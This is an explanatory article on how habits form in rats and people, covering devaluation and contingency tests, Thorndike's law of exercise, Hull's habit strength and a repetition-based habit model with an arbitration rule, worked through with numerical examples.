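# Habits formed by repetition: models in which past actions, not reward values, drive behaviour

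## What is a habit, and how is one tested for?

In the psychology of learning, a habit is an action that a situation triggers without the agent considering its likely outcome. Someone who flicks a light switch despite knowing the bulb has burnt out is acting from habit. Psychologists contrast habits with goal-directed actions, which an agent chooses because of what it expects them to produce and how much it currently wants that outcome. Much of what they know about the difference comes from experiments in which rats and mice press levers for food, though researchers have since adapted the same methods for people.

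Theorists disagree about what builds a habit. Since the mid-2000s, many computational modellers have treated habits as stored estimates of reward, so an agent repeats an action because it was rewarding in the past. Other models leave reward out. *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) presents one in which a habit strengthens each time the agent takes the action, whatever the outcome.

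### A rat, a lever and a pellet

A hungry rat is placed in a small box with a lever, and pressing the lever sometimes delivers a food pellet. The box, with its smells and sounds, is the situation, the press is the action, and the pellet is the outcome. After some sessions the rat presses briskly, and two things could explain why. The rat may know that pressing produces pellets, and want pellets. Or the box may have come to trigger pressing directly, with the pellet playing no part at the moment of action. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes this second case as one where the rat goes on pressing even though it would reject the pellet if offered it.

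A habit's trigger can be the surroundings as a whole rather than a distinct signal such as a tone. Bouton reports that a habit of pressing weakens when experimenters move the rat to a different box.

### Outcome devaluation

Both explanations predict that the rat will press, so watching it press cannot separate them. The standard test is outcome devaluation, in which experimenters make the outcome unwanted after training and then see whether the animal continues the action that earned it. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) illustrates the method with an experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981.

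Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, while delivering the other kind regardless of what the rats did. They then removed the lever and induced stomach illness after each rat ate one of the two foods, until it refused that food. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free one. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever and counted presses without delivering either kind of pellet.

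The free pellet controls for a general loss of appetite. Every rat had eaten both foods and fallen ill after one of them, so a loss of appetite would reduce pressing equally in both groups. Only a rat that knows which pellet its pressing earned has a reason to press less when that pellet is the one paired with illness. The rats did press less in that case, so their pressing was goal-directed. Equal pressing in the two groups would have counted as a habit. Animals trained for far longer often keep pressing even when the pellet they earned is the one paired with illness, and Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, describe such persistence as a defining mark of habitual behaviour.

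Besides pairing a food with illness, experimenters can devalue it by feeding it to the animal until the animal has had enough. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse had 45 minutes of access to a flavour of Ensure, a liquid food, before an unrewarded lever test. On one test day this was the flavour the mouse had earned by pressing the lever, and on another it was a flavour the mouse had only received outside the training setting. Each mouse could therefore serve as its own comparison, which is harder to arrange with illness because a learned aversion does not wear off by the next day.

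The test is run without pellets so that any difference between the groups has to come from what the rats learned in training. If pressing still delivered the spoiled pellet, a rat could press, find the food disgusting, and press less, without having known beforehand what pressing produced. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) notes that when the devalued outcome still follows the action, animals suppress an extensively trained response about as fast as a modestly trained one. Because pressing declines in every animal once the pellets stop, researchers need a control group or a control day, and cannot simply compare the test with the last day of training.

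### Contingency degradation and reward schedules

Devaluation changes how much the animal wants the food, while contingency degradation changes only the link between the action and the food. The review *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the typical procedure, in which an animal first learns to press for pellets and the experimenter then delivers the same pellets whether or not it presses. Pressing now gains nothing, so an animal that keeps track of what its action does will press less, while one that presses out of habit should carry on.

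Researchers measure the link with a difference of two probabilities:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If a pellet follows a press 60% of the time and never arrives otherwise, ΔP is 0.6. If a pellet is also 60% likely without a press, ΔP is zero. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) made ΔP negative. Students pressed keys for coins over three days, training at a ΔP of 0.6 and then facing blocks in which not pressing earned coins 90% of the time, for a ΔP of −0.3. Pressing now reduced their chance of earning coins, which is harsher than the classical procedure, so a habit that would persist when pressing made no difference might not persist here. In the first experiment, responding fell from about 0.9 presses per second to under 0.4. It fell just as far for a cue practised in 24 blocks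 as for one practised in 6, so the test detected no effect of the extra practice.

The way an experimenter pays the animal during training also affects what the tests find. On a ratio schedule every press has the same chance of producing a pellet. On an interval schedule a pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, and the next press collects it, much as a flower refills with nectar at its own pace. Perez and Dickinson write the ratio case as Y = nB, where B is the rate of pressing, Y the rate of pellets and n the chance that a press pays. With n at 1/20, a rat that presses 20 times a minute earns one pellet a minute, and a rat that presses 40 times earns two. For interval schedules a widely accepted form is

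Y = B / (tB + a)

where t is the average wait for a pellet and a is a constant that depends on the conditions of the experiment. Take t as one minute and a as 1. Twenty presses a minute then earn 0.95 pellets, and forty earn 0.98. The rat doubles its effort for almost nothing.

Interval schedules produce habits more readily than ratio schedules. When Dickinson and colleagues matched rats in 1983 for pellets per press, and then for pellets per minute, devaluation reduced pressing after ratio training but not after interval training. Dickinson proposes that an animal learns what its action does by experiencing that more of the action brings more of the outcome. On an interval schedule, this correlation nearly vanishes once pressing is fast. His explanation remains contested. Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019) tested it on rats and rejected it in *Goal-directed control on interval schedules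 does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*. Bouton instead emphasizes how predictable the reward has become, since an animal may stop attending to an action whose result no longer surprises it.

### What else persistence can mean

In both tests, experimenters conclude that an animal has a habit when it does not press less. Balleine and Dezfouli object that this amounts to asserting the null hypothesis, the assumption that two groups do not differ, merely because no difference was found. A small or noisy experiment can miss a real drop in pressing and so wrongly suggest a habit.

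Even a real lack of difference has explanations other than habit. The animal may be confused by the change, or may have forgotten which food the lever produced. It may know that the lever yields grain and that grain is now disgusting, yet fail to combine these facts. In each case the goal-directed system still controls behaviour but works badly. Balleine and Dezfouli raise this possibility for people with psychiatric conditions, addictions or brain damage, in whom a failed test shows that behaviour is not goal-directed in the normal way but does not show whether it is habitual. A further complication is that a conditioned reflex, such as salivating at a bell, is also insensitive to whether the animal's action produces the food.

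Another possibility is that the devaluation did not work. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that this happens in human experiments where volunteers eat a snack until they are full and then press keys to earn more of it, because a full volunteer may still want the snack for later. They replaced food with money and told participants that one of two prizes, such as gold, would now reduce their earnings. Of 107 students, 71 sharply cut their pressing for that prize. The other 36 adjusted less and also rated the prize as less unpleasant than the 71 did, which suggests that some had missed or misread the announcement. Across individuals, behaviour changed more when the devaluation had worked better (a correlation of 0.32). Two older snack datasets gave weaker correlations in the same direction, 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are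 modest and come from exploratory analyses, so they don't explain away all of the persistence, but they do mean that a raw persistence score mixes habit with incomplete devaluation.

Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reached a compatible view using a related kind of experiment, in which cues for an outcome prompt people or animals to perform the action that earns it. Weak methods of devaluing the outcome, such as satiety, left this effect intact, but strong, complete devaluation substantially disrupted it.

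When a task has only two keys and the correct one has changed, every error lands on the old key, so a random error looks the same as a habitual one. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* lists this among the limitations of its own two-key design.

### Values, policies and a rule for learning

To describe habits more exactly, theorists take most of their terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward. The value of an action is the reward that the agent expects from it. For example, the rat might have a chain to pull as well as a lever to press, with a pellet scored as 1 and no pellet as 0. If pressing the lever delivers a pellet on 80% of attempts and pulling the chain does so on 20%, a rat with enough experience of both should value pressing at about 0.8 and pulling at about 0.2.

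Values alone do not fix behaviour. An agent also needs a policy, meaning its probabilities of taking each action in each situation. A common way to get from values to a policy is the softmax rule, which Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, use in their tutorial models. Writing Q for value, the rule for two actions is

P(lever) = exp(β × Q_lever) / [exp(β × Q_lever) + exp(β × Q_chain)]

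The inverse temperature β sets how closely choices follow the values. With β at 0, the rat ignores the values and chooses each action half the time. It presses the lever 65% of the time with β at 1, 86% at 3, and more than 99% at 10. Only the gap between the two values matters here, so a rat with values of 0.7 and 0.1 would behave identically.

The values themselves have to come from experience. A great many learning models use one error-correcting rule for this:

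new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (target − old estimate)

The learning rate lies between 0 and 1, and the term in brackets is the error, the difference between what the agent expected and what it experienced. Each experience reduces that difference by a fixed fraction. Sutton and Barto (2018) give a simple example in the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* of *Reinforcement Learning*, where the estimated value of a state moves towards the total reward that followed a visit to it.

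What the agent learns depends on the target. A value learner's target is the reward, so its error is a reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. A repetition learner's target is 1 for the action the agent has just taken and 0 for every other action. Its estimate for each action then tracks how regularly the agent has taken that action in that situation, which is the action's habit strength. Its error is an action prediction error, the action taken minus the habit system's prediction of it. Wilson and Collins include a learner of this sort in their tutorial as the "choice kernel" and turn its estimates into choices with the same softmax rule.

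The two learners diverge whenever an action goes unrewarded. Suppose the lever's value and habit strength are both 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the rat presses the lever without getting a reward. The value learner's target is 0, so its estimate falls to 0.45. The repetition learner's target is 1, because the rat did press, so its estimate rises to 0.55. After ten unrewarded presses, the value has fallen to about 0.17 and the habit strength has risen to about 0.83. The chain's value is unchanged, since the rat has learned nothing new about it, but its habit strength has shrunk with every press of the lever.

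Modellers distinguish two ways of computing an action's value. Model-free reinforcement learning stores a value for each action and updates it from past rewards, as the value learner above does. It keeps no record of what the action leads to, so the stored 0.8 does not show whether grain or sugar produced it. Model-based reinforcement learning learns what each action leads to and what each result is worth, and uses both to work out the action's value when choosing. A rat that chose this way would value the lever less as soon as it came to detest the grain.

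Many modellers equate goal-directed action with the model-based method and habit with the model-free one, but the equation of habit with the model-free method is disputed. Outcome devaluation does little to resolve this dispute because the rat acquires its aversion to the outcome while the lever is out of reach. Neither a stored value nor a habit strength for pressing changes during that time, so a rat relying on either would start the test by pressing as before.

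## Where did the idea that repetition alone builds habits come from?

The American psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), explained habit as a physical change in the nervous system. He supposed that each nerve current makes its path a little easier for the next current to follow, just as a sheet of paper folds more easily along an old crease and running water deepens its own channel. This mechanism does not depend on whether the action turned out well.

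James took part of his account from the physiologist William Carpenter, who held that people tend to repeat what they have done before in similar circumstances, "without any consciously formed purpose, or anticipation of results". This is close to the modern definition of a habit, and James's examples would still illustrate it. He reported that absent-minded people who went to their bedroom to change for dinner had taken off one garment after another and ended up in bed. When he was back in Paris after ten years, James walked in a daydream from his old school to the stairs of an apartment where he no longer lived.

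He also passed on the philosopher Alexander Bain's advice to allow no exceptions while a habit is new. James likened a lapse to dropping a ball of string, which undoes more than many turns of winding can restore. The repetition learner described earlier behaves similarly once its habit is strong. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single lapse lowers a habit strength of 0.9 to 0.81, and the agent needs about six repetitions to recover. At a strength of 0.5, it needs only about one repetition to recover from a lapse.

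James's evidence was anecdotal, and none of it separates repetition from reward, because the actions he described had also been rewarded. Undressing at night had always led to sleep, and the walk from school had always led home. He attributed the path a nerve current first takes to chance blockages, and admitted that this explanation was vague.

### Thorndike's two laws

Edward Thorndike, who had worked with James at Harvard, studied learning through experiments on animals. According to Woodworth's memoir *Edward Lee Thorndike*, earlier experimenters had given people a fixed lesson, such as a poem or Morse code, whereas Thorndike gave chicks, cats and dogs problems with several possible responses. A cat shut in a box might claw at the bars, push at a gap or turn the button that opened the door. Practice alone did not obviously explain why cats came to favour turning the button.

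Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, proposed two laws to explain all learning. Under the law of effect, a response that brings the animal satisfaction becomes more strongly connected with the situation, and one that brings discomfort becomes less strongly connected. Greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a greater change. Under the law of exercise, a response becomes more strongly connected with a situation in proportion to how often the animal has made it there, and to the average vigour and duration of the connection. Later accounts often add that disuse weakens the connection. Thorndike's formal statement of the law does not include this, though he mentions disuse elsewhere in the chapter.

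Thorndike's laws of exercise (repetition) and effect (satisfaction) each hold only when other things are equal, including the factor the other law covers. He allowed that an indifferent response made often may become more closely connected to a situation than a more satisfying one made rarely. He also wrote that a trainer can teach an action while keeping reward and punishment neutral, by getting the animal to perform it much more often than any alternative. Experimenters today who hold reward constant and vary repetition are testing the same claim in people.

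Under either law, the animal learns a link between situation and response. Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, stresses that Thorndike did not make satisfaction part of that link. Satisfaction strengthened the link, but the animal did not learn to expect anything. A rat that learned only in this way would keep pressing a lever for a spoiled pellet, even though reward had built the habit.

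### Why repetition could not do the whole job

Thorndike thought the law of effect was more basic than the law of exercise. The psychologist Stevenson Smith had argued in 1908 that practice and chance were enough to explain learning. An animal in difficulty tries one response after another until something works, so it makes the successful response on every occasion and each of the others only on some. Practice should therefore strengthen the successful response most.

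Thorndike checked the arithmetic with an imaginary animal that has three responses, A, B and C, of which only B ends the difficulty. Suppose it tries each response once, in random order, and stops at B. Across the six possible orders it makes B six times and A and C three times each, so Smith is right. But animals commonly repeat a response many times before they change it. If this one makes each failed response six times before trying another, the same six orders produce six Bs and eighteen each of A and C. Because the animal has now practised A and C more than B, B comes later and later until the animal fails altogether.

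Any learner that relies only on repetition strengthens whatever it already does, so something else has to pick the right action often enough for that action to become a habit. In the model that Miller and colleagues proposed in 2019, which revives the law of exercise, a separate goal-directed system picks the action.

Thorndike objected on different grounds to the zoologist Herbert Jennings, who held that an animal's passage from one bodily state to another becomes easier with repetition, until the animal skips the steps between. Thorndike replied that repetition tends to keep a series intact. A schoolboy who has counted thousands of times does not begin to count 1, 2, 10, and someone who knows Hamlet's soliloquy by heart finds it hard to go straight from the first word to the last.

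### Four-inch lines in the dark

Around 1930 Thorndike returned to the study of learning and announced, "I was wrong." Hearst describes the best known of the experiments that changed Thorndike's mind. Blindfolded volunteers drew hundreds of lines, trying to make each one four inches long, and got no feedback. If repetition alone strengthens a response, the lengths each person drew most often at first should have become more common, and the lines more uniform. Thorndike did not generally find either change. When he told people the actual length of each line, they improved.

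Thorndike concluded that exercise, or repetition, might play some part in linking responses to situations, but not an important one. On his revised view, repetition matters mainly because an animal has to make a response before the law of effect can strengthen it.

The experiment is weaker evidence against repetition than it first appears, because whether common lengths should become more common depends on how habit strength turns into action, which Thorndike's law did not specify. Suppose that someone draws short lines 60% of the time and long lines 40%, that the habit strengths match at 0.6 and 0.4, and that the learning rate is 0.1. Drawing a short line raises the strength for short lines to 0.64, and drawing a long line lowers it to 0.54. If the person draws each length in proportion to its strength, the average strength for short lines after one more drawing is 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.54,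 which is still 0.6. If the person instead chooses by the softmax rule with an inverse temperature of 5, short lines make up 73% of the drawings and the average rises to about 0.61.

This only partly defends the law of exercise. Even in the first case, each person should drift over a long run towards one length or the other, so Thorndike's failure to find growing uniformity is still evidence against a habit that grows quickly, though weaker evidence against one that grows slowly.

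The task also limits what the result can show about habits. The volunteers were trying to hit a target on every attempt, so they were pursuing a goal throughout. Lines drawn by feel also vary through imprecision, unlike choices between a lever and a chain. Thorndike measured accuracy and uniformity, not whether drawing hundreds of four-inch lines made it harder to draw a six-inch one, which is closer to what people mean by a habit. The improvement with feedback is ambiguous too, because being told a line's length gives a person information for correcting the next one, whether or not it is satisfying.

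Thorndike also withdrew half of the law of effect. In one set of experiments, young chicks chose among three alleys. One led to a minute of what he called "freedom, food, and company", and the other two led to 30 seconds in a small space. Reward strengthened a choice, but confinement did little to weaken one. Hearst points out that half a minute of confinement is a mild punishment compared with that reward. Thorndike's son Robert, who ran many of the studies, recalled that chicks were often reluctant to enter any alley just after punishment, and that the scoring left those trials out. Under the two laws of 1911, a punished choice would also gain strength from being made and lose strength from the discomfort, so a small net change would not show that either influence is absent.

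### Guthrie's cats

Edwin Guthrie stopped using reward to explain learning at about the time Thorndike stopped using exercise. Guthrie worked at the University of Washington with Stevenson Smith, whom Thorndike had criticised using arithmetic, and Guthrie and Smith wrote a textbook together. In *The Psychology of Learning*, first published in 1935, Guthrie presents association as an old idea that writers since Aristotle had recognised, and tries to see how much of learning it can explain. His rule was that when a set of stimuli accompanies a movement, those stimuli will tend to bring the movement back the next time they occur, whether or not a reward followed it.

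Guthrie thought that one pairing could fully establish the link, and that a later movement in the same situation would replace it. In the terms used earlier, this is a repetition learner with a learning rate of 1, in which the latest action has all the habit strength and every other action has none. Practice still matters because a skill consists of many small movements, and the person must attach each one to many slightly different sets of stimuli. Reward matters only indirectly. When a cat escapes from a box, the situation ends, so no later movement can replace the one that got the cat out.

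Guthrie and his colleague George Horton tested this with their own puzzle box and published the results in 1946 as *Cats in a Puzzle Box*. The box had a glass front and a pole inside, and the door opened when a cat moved the pole in any way. A camera photographed the cat at that moment. Individual cats often escaped in nearly the same posture from one trial to the next. One might back into the pole, while another rubbed its flank against it. Guthrie and Horton took this as evidence that each cat was repeating its last movement in the box, including details that didn't affect whether the door opened.

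The law of effect can also explain the photographs, since escape had followed the posture shown in each one. Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard raised a more damaging objection in 1979. They found that cats rubbed against such a pole when they could see a person, even if rubbing opened nothing, but not when nobody was in view. Rubbing is how cats greet people, so much of the sameness in the photographs may have come from instinct rather than from either kind of learning.

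### Hull's habit strength

Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, put habit into an equation in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). In simplified notation, habit strength H grows with the number N of reinforced repetitions as

H = M(1 − e^(−kN))

where M is the ceiling and k sets the speed of growth. Each reinforced repetition closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. If that fraction is a tenth and the ceiling is 100, H reaches 10 after one repetition, 65 after ten and 88 after twenty. Forty repetitions bring it to about 98, after which further training adds almost nothing.

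In Hull's 1943 theory, only reinforced repetitions strengthened a habit, meaning those soon followed by a reduction in some need, as when food relieves hunger. An unrewarded press added nothing to habit strength, H, but built up a separate inhibition, which Hull subtracted when he predicted behaviour, whereas in the repetition learner an unrewarded press still strengthens the habit. Reward determines whether Hull's H grows, but H contains neither a record of what the reward was nor a forecast of reward.

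Motivation enters when the animal acts. Hull multiplied habit strength by drive, D, which for a rat in a lever box is mostly hunger:

tendency to respond = H × D

If a rat's habit strength (H) is 80 and its drive is at the maximum of 1, its response tendency is 80. At a quarter of that drive the tendency is 20, and with no drive the rat does not press, although its habit is intact. Because Hull's model multiplies habit strength by drive, hunger affects a well-practised action more than a new one.

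Drive is general, however, so Hull's equation predicts that rats with the same training and the same hunger will press equally. The two groups in Adams and Dickinson's devaluation experiments, described earlier, met both conditions but pressed at different rates. The equation fits animals that keep pressing after very long training, but it leaves out what these rats evidently knew about the pellet they were working for.

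In Hull's 1943 theory, a larger reward raised M, the ceiling on habit strength. But Leo Crespi had shown in 1942 that rats quickly ran faster or slower when he changed the amount of food at the end of a runway, which is hard to explain with a habit that changes slowly. By 1952 Hull had moved the size of the reward out of habit strength and into a separate incentive term.

### Habits in everyday life

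The repetition view returned to prominence through social psychologists who wanted to know why people's intentions often fail to predict what they do. *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life* (Ouellette and Wood, 1998) combined earlier studies that had measured past behaviour, intentions and later behaviour. For actions that people can repeat often in a stable setting, such as wearing a seat belt, past frequency predicted future behaviour directly, and Ouellette and Wood took it as a measure of habit strength. For actions that come up rarely, such as getting a flu vaccination, intentions predicted behaviour better.

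Wendy Wood and David Neal (2007), in *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface*, turned this into a theory. People slowly learn associations between an action and whatever has regularly accompanied it, such as a place or a preceding action. After that, the setting triggers the action without first activating a goal. Goals still matter early on because they give people a reason to repeat the action, which is the help Thorndike had said repetition needs. Wood and Neal allowed that a setting might also acquire motivating power through past rewards.

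Survey data cannot show how much repetition contributes to habits. Someone who has drunk coffee at the same table every morning for years has repeated the action thousands of times and has probably enjoyed it most of the time. Past frequency would predict that they will do it again tomorrow whether James, Thorndike or Hull was right.

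## How does a habit model with no reward values work?

Miller and colleagues' 2019 model avoids the problem in Thorndike's arithmetic by pairing a system that learns from repetition with a second system that learns about reward.

The habit system stores how regularly the agent has taken each action in each situation, and the goal-directed system stores what each action tends to yield. An arbiter weights each system's influence on the next choice, and a softmax rule converts the combined result into the probability of choosing each action. Collingwood's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain* (2025), gives the equations for a single type of reward.

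### Habit strengths follow what the agent does

Habit strength H follows the repetition learner's rule:

H_new = H + α_H × (a − H)

Here a is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for all others, α_H is the habit learning rate, and the term in brackets is the action prediction error.

The learning rate determines how much a habit strength depends on recent choices rather than older ones. At a rate of 0.1, the last ten choices account for about 65% of it. At 0.01, they account for only about 10%, so older choices matter far more. With Guthrie's learning rate of 1, only the latest choice counts.

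Suppose a rat can press a lever or pull a chain. Both habit strengths start at 0.5, both values start at 0, and each system learns at a rate of 0.1. The rat presses the lever twice, pulls the chain once and presses the lever twice more. It receives pellets on the first and fourth trials.

| Trial | Action | Pellet | Action prediction error for the lever | Lever's habit strength afterwards | Lever's value afterwards |
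|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lever | Yes | +0.500 | 0.550 | 0.100 |
| 2 | Lever | No | +0.450 | 0.595 | 0.090 |
| 3 | Chain | No | −0.595 | 0.536 | 0.090 |
| 4 | Lever | Yes | +0.465 | 0.582 | 0.181 |
| 5 | Lever | No | +0.418 | 0.624 | 0.163 |

The chain's habit strength is always 1 minus the lever's, and the chain's value stays at 0. If no pellets had arrived, the lever's value would also have stayed at 0, but the habit strengths would be the same. The one pull of the chain lowers the lever's habit strength by 0.060, more than the 0.045 that the press before it added, because by then the habit system predicted a press.

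The reason for each press does not affect the calculation either. Whether the rat pressed on trial 4 because it expected a pellet, because it was used to pressing, or because an experimenter had locked the chain, the lever's habit strength rises to 0.582. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues stress that the habit system learns from every past action, including those controlled by the goal-directed system. An action that the goal-directed system keeps choosing therefore becomes a habit.

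In this model, reward affects habits only by changing how often the animal acts. Suppose the goal-directed system alone chooses between a lever worth 0.5 and a chain worth nothing, using a softmax with an inverse temperature of 5. The rat presses the lever 92% of the time, so the lever's habit strength approaches 0.92. If the experimenter doubles the reward, the rat presses 99% of the time and the habit strength approaches 0.99. A rat forced to press on 99% of trials without reward would develop the same habit. In Hull's 1943 theory, by contrast, a larger reward directly raised the maximum habit strength.

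### What repetition does on its own

Without a goal-directed system, the habit system can create a preference for one action even if neither action is rewarded. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* includes a habit-only model of this kind, in which two habit strengths start at 0.5 and a softmax turns them directly into choices.

Let x be the habit strength of action A, so that 1 − x is the strength of action B. (If the two do not add up to 1 at first, they soon will, because each trial closes a fraction α_H of the gap between their sum and 1.) If the softmax multiplies each strength by k, the probability of choosing A is

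P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(2x − 1)))

On each trial, the agent chooses A with probability P, which raises x by α_H(1 − x). Otherwise it chooses B, which lowers x by α_H × x. The average change is therefore

P × α_H(1 − x) − (1 − P) × α_H × x = α_H(P − x)

On average, x moves towards P, the current probability of choosing A, and can settle only where the two are equal. One such point is x = 0.5, where P is 0.5 for any k.

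The agent stays near even choice if small disturbances tend to shrink. Near x = 0.5, the slope of P is k/2. Suppose a chance run of A choices has lifted x from 0.50 to 0.51. If k is 1, P rises only to 0.505, which is less than x, so x tends to fall back. If k is 4, P rises to 0.52, which is more than x, so x tends to rise further. The slope is 1 at k = 2, so even choice is stable when k is below 2 and unstable when k is above 2.

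Above the boundary, the agent drifts until x and P are equal again, nearer one of the extremes. Solving x = P numerically gives the share of choices that eventually go to the favoured action.

| k | Share of choices going to the favoured action |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | 50% |
| 2.1 | 69% |
| 2.5 | 86% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 4 | 98% |

The equations treat A and B the same, so chance decides which becomes the favourite. At k = 4 and a learning rate of 0.1, a single choice of A raises its habit strength from 0.5 to 0.55 and the probability of choosing it again to 60%. While the preference is small, it grows by about a tenth per trial on average and so doubles in about seven trials. Once the agent has settled into choosing A 98% of the time, it would take seven choices of B in a row to bring A's habit strength below one half, and the chance that such a run starts on any given trial is about one in two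 million.

The learning rate determines how quickly a preference grows and how far a single choice can shift it, but it does not affect whether even choice is stable.

Repetition still has some effect below the boundary. With k at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, an agent has about a 52.5% chance of repeating its first choice on the next trial. On average, this bias halves in about 14 trials, so the agent's choices come in slightly longer runs than coin flips would produce, but it develops no lasting preference.

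An agent with k at 4 would look to an observer as if it strongly preferred A, although A pays no more than B.

### What the goal-directed system adds

The goal-directed system estimates the value Q of the action the agent took, using the reward R that followed:

Q_new = Q + α_Q × (R − Q)

This is the value learner described earlier. Miller and colleagues' original version, however, kept different types of reward separate, which Collingwood says lets the agent adapt when its needs change.

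Collingwood classes this system as model-based. In their chapter, Miller and colleagues suggest that both model-based and model-free learning could serve goal-directed control, since both estimate expected reward. On this view, habits are distinct because they involve no estimate of value, whereas the more common view is that they are distinct because they lack a model of what actions lead to.

The two systems meet in a single number for each action, which Collingwood calls the drive, D:

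D = w × β_H × H + (1 − w) × β_Q × Q

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the habit system's share of control. The constants β_H and β_Q scale the two systems. A softmax over the drives gives the probability of each action.

Suppose that w is 0.2 and both scaling constants are 5. After the five trials above, the lever's drive is about 1.28 (0.62 from habit plus 0.65 from value), while the chain's is 0.38, all from habit. The probability that the rat presses the lever is then 71%, compared with 69% if the goal-directed system had full control and 78% if the habit system did. Both systems contribute to every choice, so it makes little sense in this model to ask whether a particular press was a habit.

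In the calculation for repetition alone, k multiplied the habit strengths. In the full model's drive, w × β_H takes the place of k, so repetition can sustain a preference without help from reward only if w × β_H is greater than 2.

### How the arbiter sets the weight

When the paper came out, a press release from the University of Warwick (2019) quoted a member of the team as saying that "in certain situations" the desire for the best outcome can override habits. The arbitration rule has to specify those situations. In Collingwood's account, it does so using two quantities. The first, g, measures how much the agent's choice matters to the reward it expects:

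g = √( Σ π_a × (Q_a − Q̄)² )

Here π_a is the probability of choosing action a, and Q̄ is the average of the values, weighted by those probabilities. Collingwood describes g as a measure of the contingency between actions and outcomes. The second quantity, h, measures how unequal the habit strengths are:

h = √( Σ (H_a − H̄)² )

where H̄ is their plain average. The weight on the habit system is then

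w = 1 / (1 + exp(w_g × g − w_h × h − w_0))

A larger g lowers the weight on habit, and a larger h raises it. The constants w_g and w_h set the strength of these two effects, and w_0 is a fixed bias.

With two actions, these formulas simplify. If the agent chooses A with probability p, g is the gap between the two actions' values multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), and h is √2 times the distance of A's habit strength from 0.5. The following table uses a value gap of 0.5, w_g = w_h = 5 and w_0 = 0, and assumes that A's habit strength has come to equal p.

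| Share of choices going to A | g | h | Weight on habit, w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 98% | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

The rewards are the same in every row. The weight shifts towards habit partly because the habit strengths become more unequal and partly because g shrinks as the agent settles on A. An agent that almost always takes one action rarely experiences the alternative, so its choice seems to matter less by this measure. This resembles Dickinson's explanation of why interval schedules produce habits.

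This creates a second way for repetition to reinforce itself. Repeatedly choosing A strengthens the habit for A and also increases the influence of all habits on the next choice.

### When the better action changes

In their chapter, Miller and colleagues illustrate the model with a simulated reversal. Action A produces a reward with a probability of 0.5 and action B never does. After 1,000 trials the two probabilities swap.

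Before the swap, the goal-directed system learns that A is worth about 0.5 and B is worth nothing. Its estimate for A keeps fluctuating because only half of the choices of A are rewarded. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate would typically be about 0.11 away from the true value. Each choice of A strengthens the habit of choosing it, whether or not that choice is rewarded. As habits strengthen, the weight on the goal-directed system gradually declines.

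After the swap, the goal-directed system soon learns that B is now the more valuable action. At a learning rate of 0.1, two rewarded choices of B would raise its value from 0 to 0.19, which is more than A's value after ten unrewarded choices. The habit system changes much more slowly. A habit strength moves on average towards the share of choices that its action receives, so the strength for A cannot start to decline until A's share of choices falls below that strength. In the simulation, the habit system begins to favour B only once the agent is choosing B fairly consistently, long after the reversal.

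In the meantime the agent's values favour B while its habits favour A, and the weight decides between them. The two actions are equally likely when

(1 − w) × β_Q × (Q_B − Q_A) = w × β_H × (H_A − H_B)

Suppose the two scaling constants are equal, B is worth 0.5 more than A, and the habit strengths are 0.95 for A and 0.05 for B. Then w, the weight on the habit system, has to fall to 0.36 before the agent chooses B half the time. In the simulation, the weight on the goal-directed system recovers after the reversal. The chapter attributes this to a growing gap between the overall rate of reinforcement and the rate associated with the goal-directed system. The agent then starts to choose B, and its habits eventually shift to B too.

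The arbitration rule in Collingwood's account would behave somewhat differently. When A stops being rewarded, its value falls towards that of B, which is still 0 because the agent has hardly tried it. As the gap between the values closes, g shrinks and the weight on habit, w, rises, just when the habit has stopped being useful. With the constants used in the last table and a 90% preference for A, w would go from 0.89 to 0.94. It would start to fall only after the agent had tried B, found that it was rewarded and begun to choose more evenly.

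Recovery is therefore not guaranteed. Suppose both scaling constants are 4, and the agent has practised A for so long that w is about 0.95. Then w × β_H is about 3.8, well above the boundary of 2. On average, the agent would keep choosing A in about 97% of trials, even after learning that B gives a reward half the time and A never does. It would switch only after a chance run of B choices. At a habit learning rate of 0.1, about three in a row would be enough. If β_H were 1.5 instead, w × β_H could never reach 2, and the agent would always move to B eventually.

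The simulation shows that the model can produce a habit that persists after it stops being useful and then fades. How long the habit lasts, and whether it fades at all, depends on constants that the theory does not specify and that researchers have to estimate from behaviour.

### Which parts are assumptions

The arbitration rule is the least secure part of the model. Miller and colleagues chose it because it behaves sensibly, giving habits more control when they are strong and less when actions clearly make a difference, rather than deriving it from a principle about what an agent ought to do. The rule could easily be replaced, since there are already two accounts of the weight, one based on reinforcement rates and the other on the spread of values and habit strengths. Other modellers have used different rules. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan gave control to whichever system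 was less uncertain about its values, although their habit system stored reward values. In later models, the agent uses stored values by default and deliberates only when the likely gain in accuracy is worth the time.

Many of the model's predictions depend on the weight w. An agent with strong habits but a low w would still behave in a goal-directed way. If an experiment contradicted the model's prediction of when behaviour becomes habitual, the arbitration rule could be wrong, and habits could still grow through repetition.

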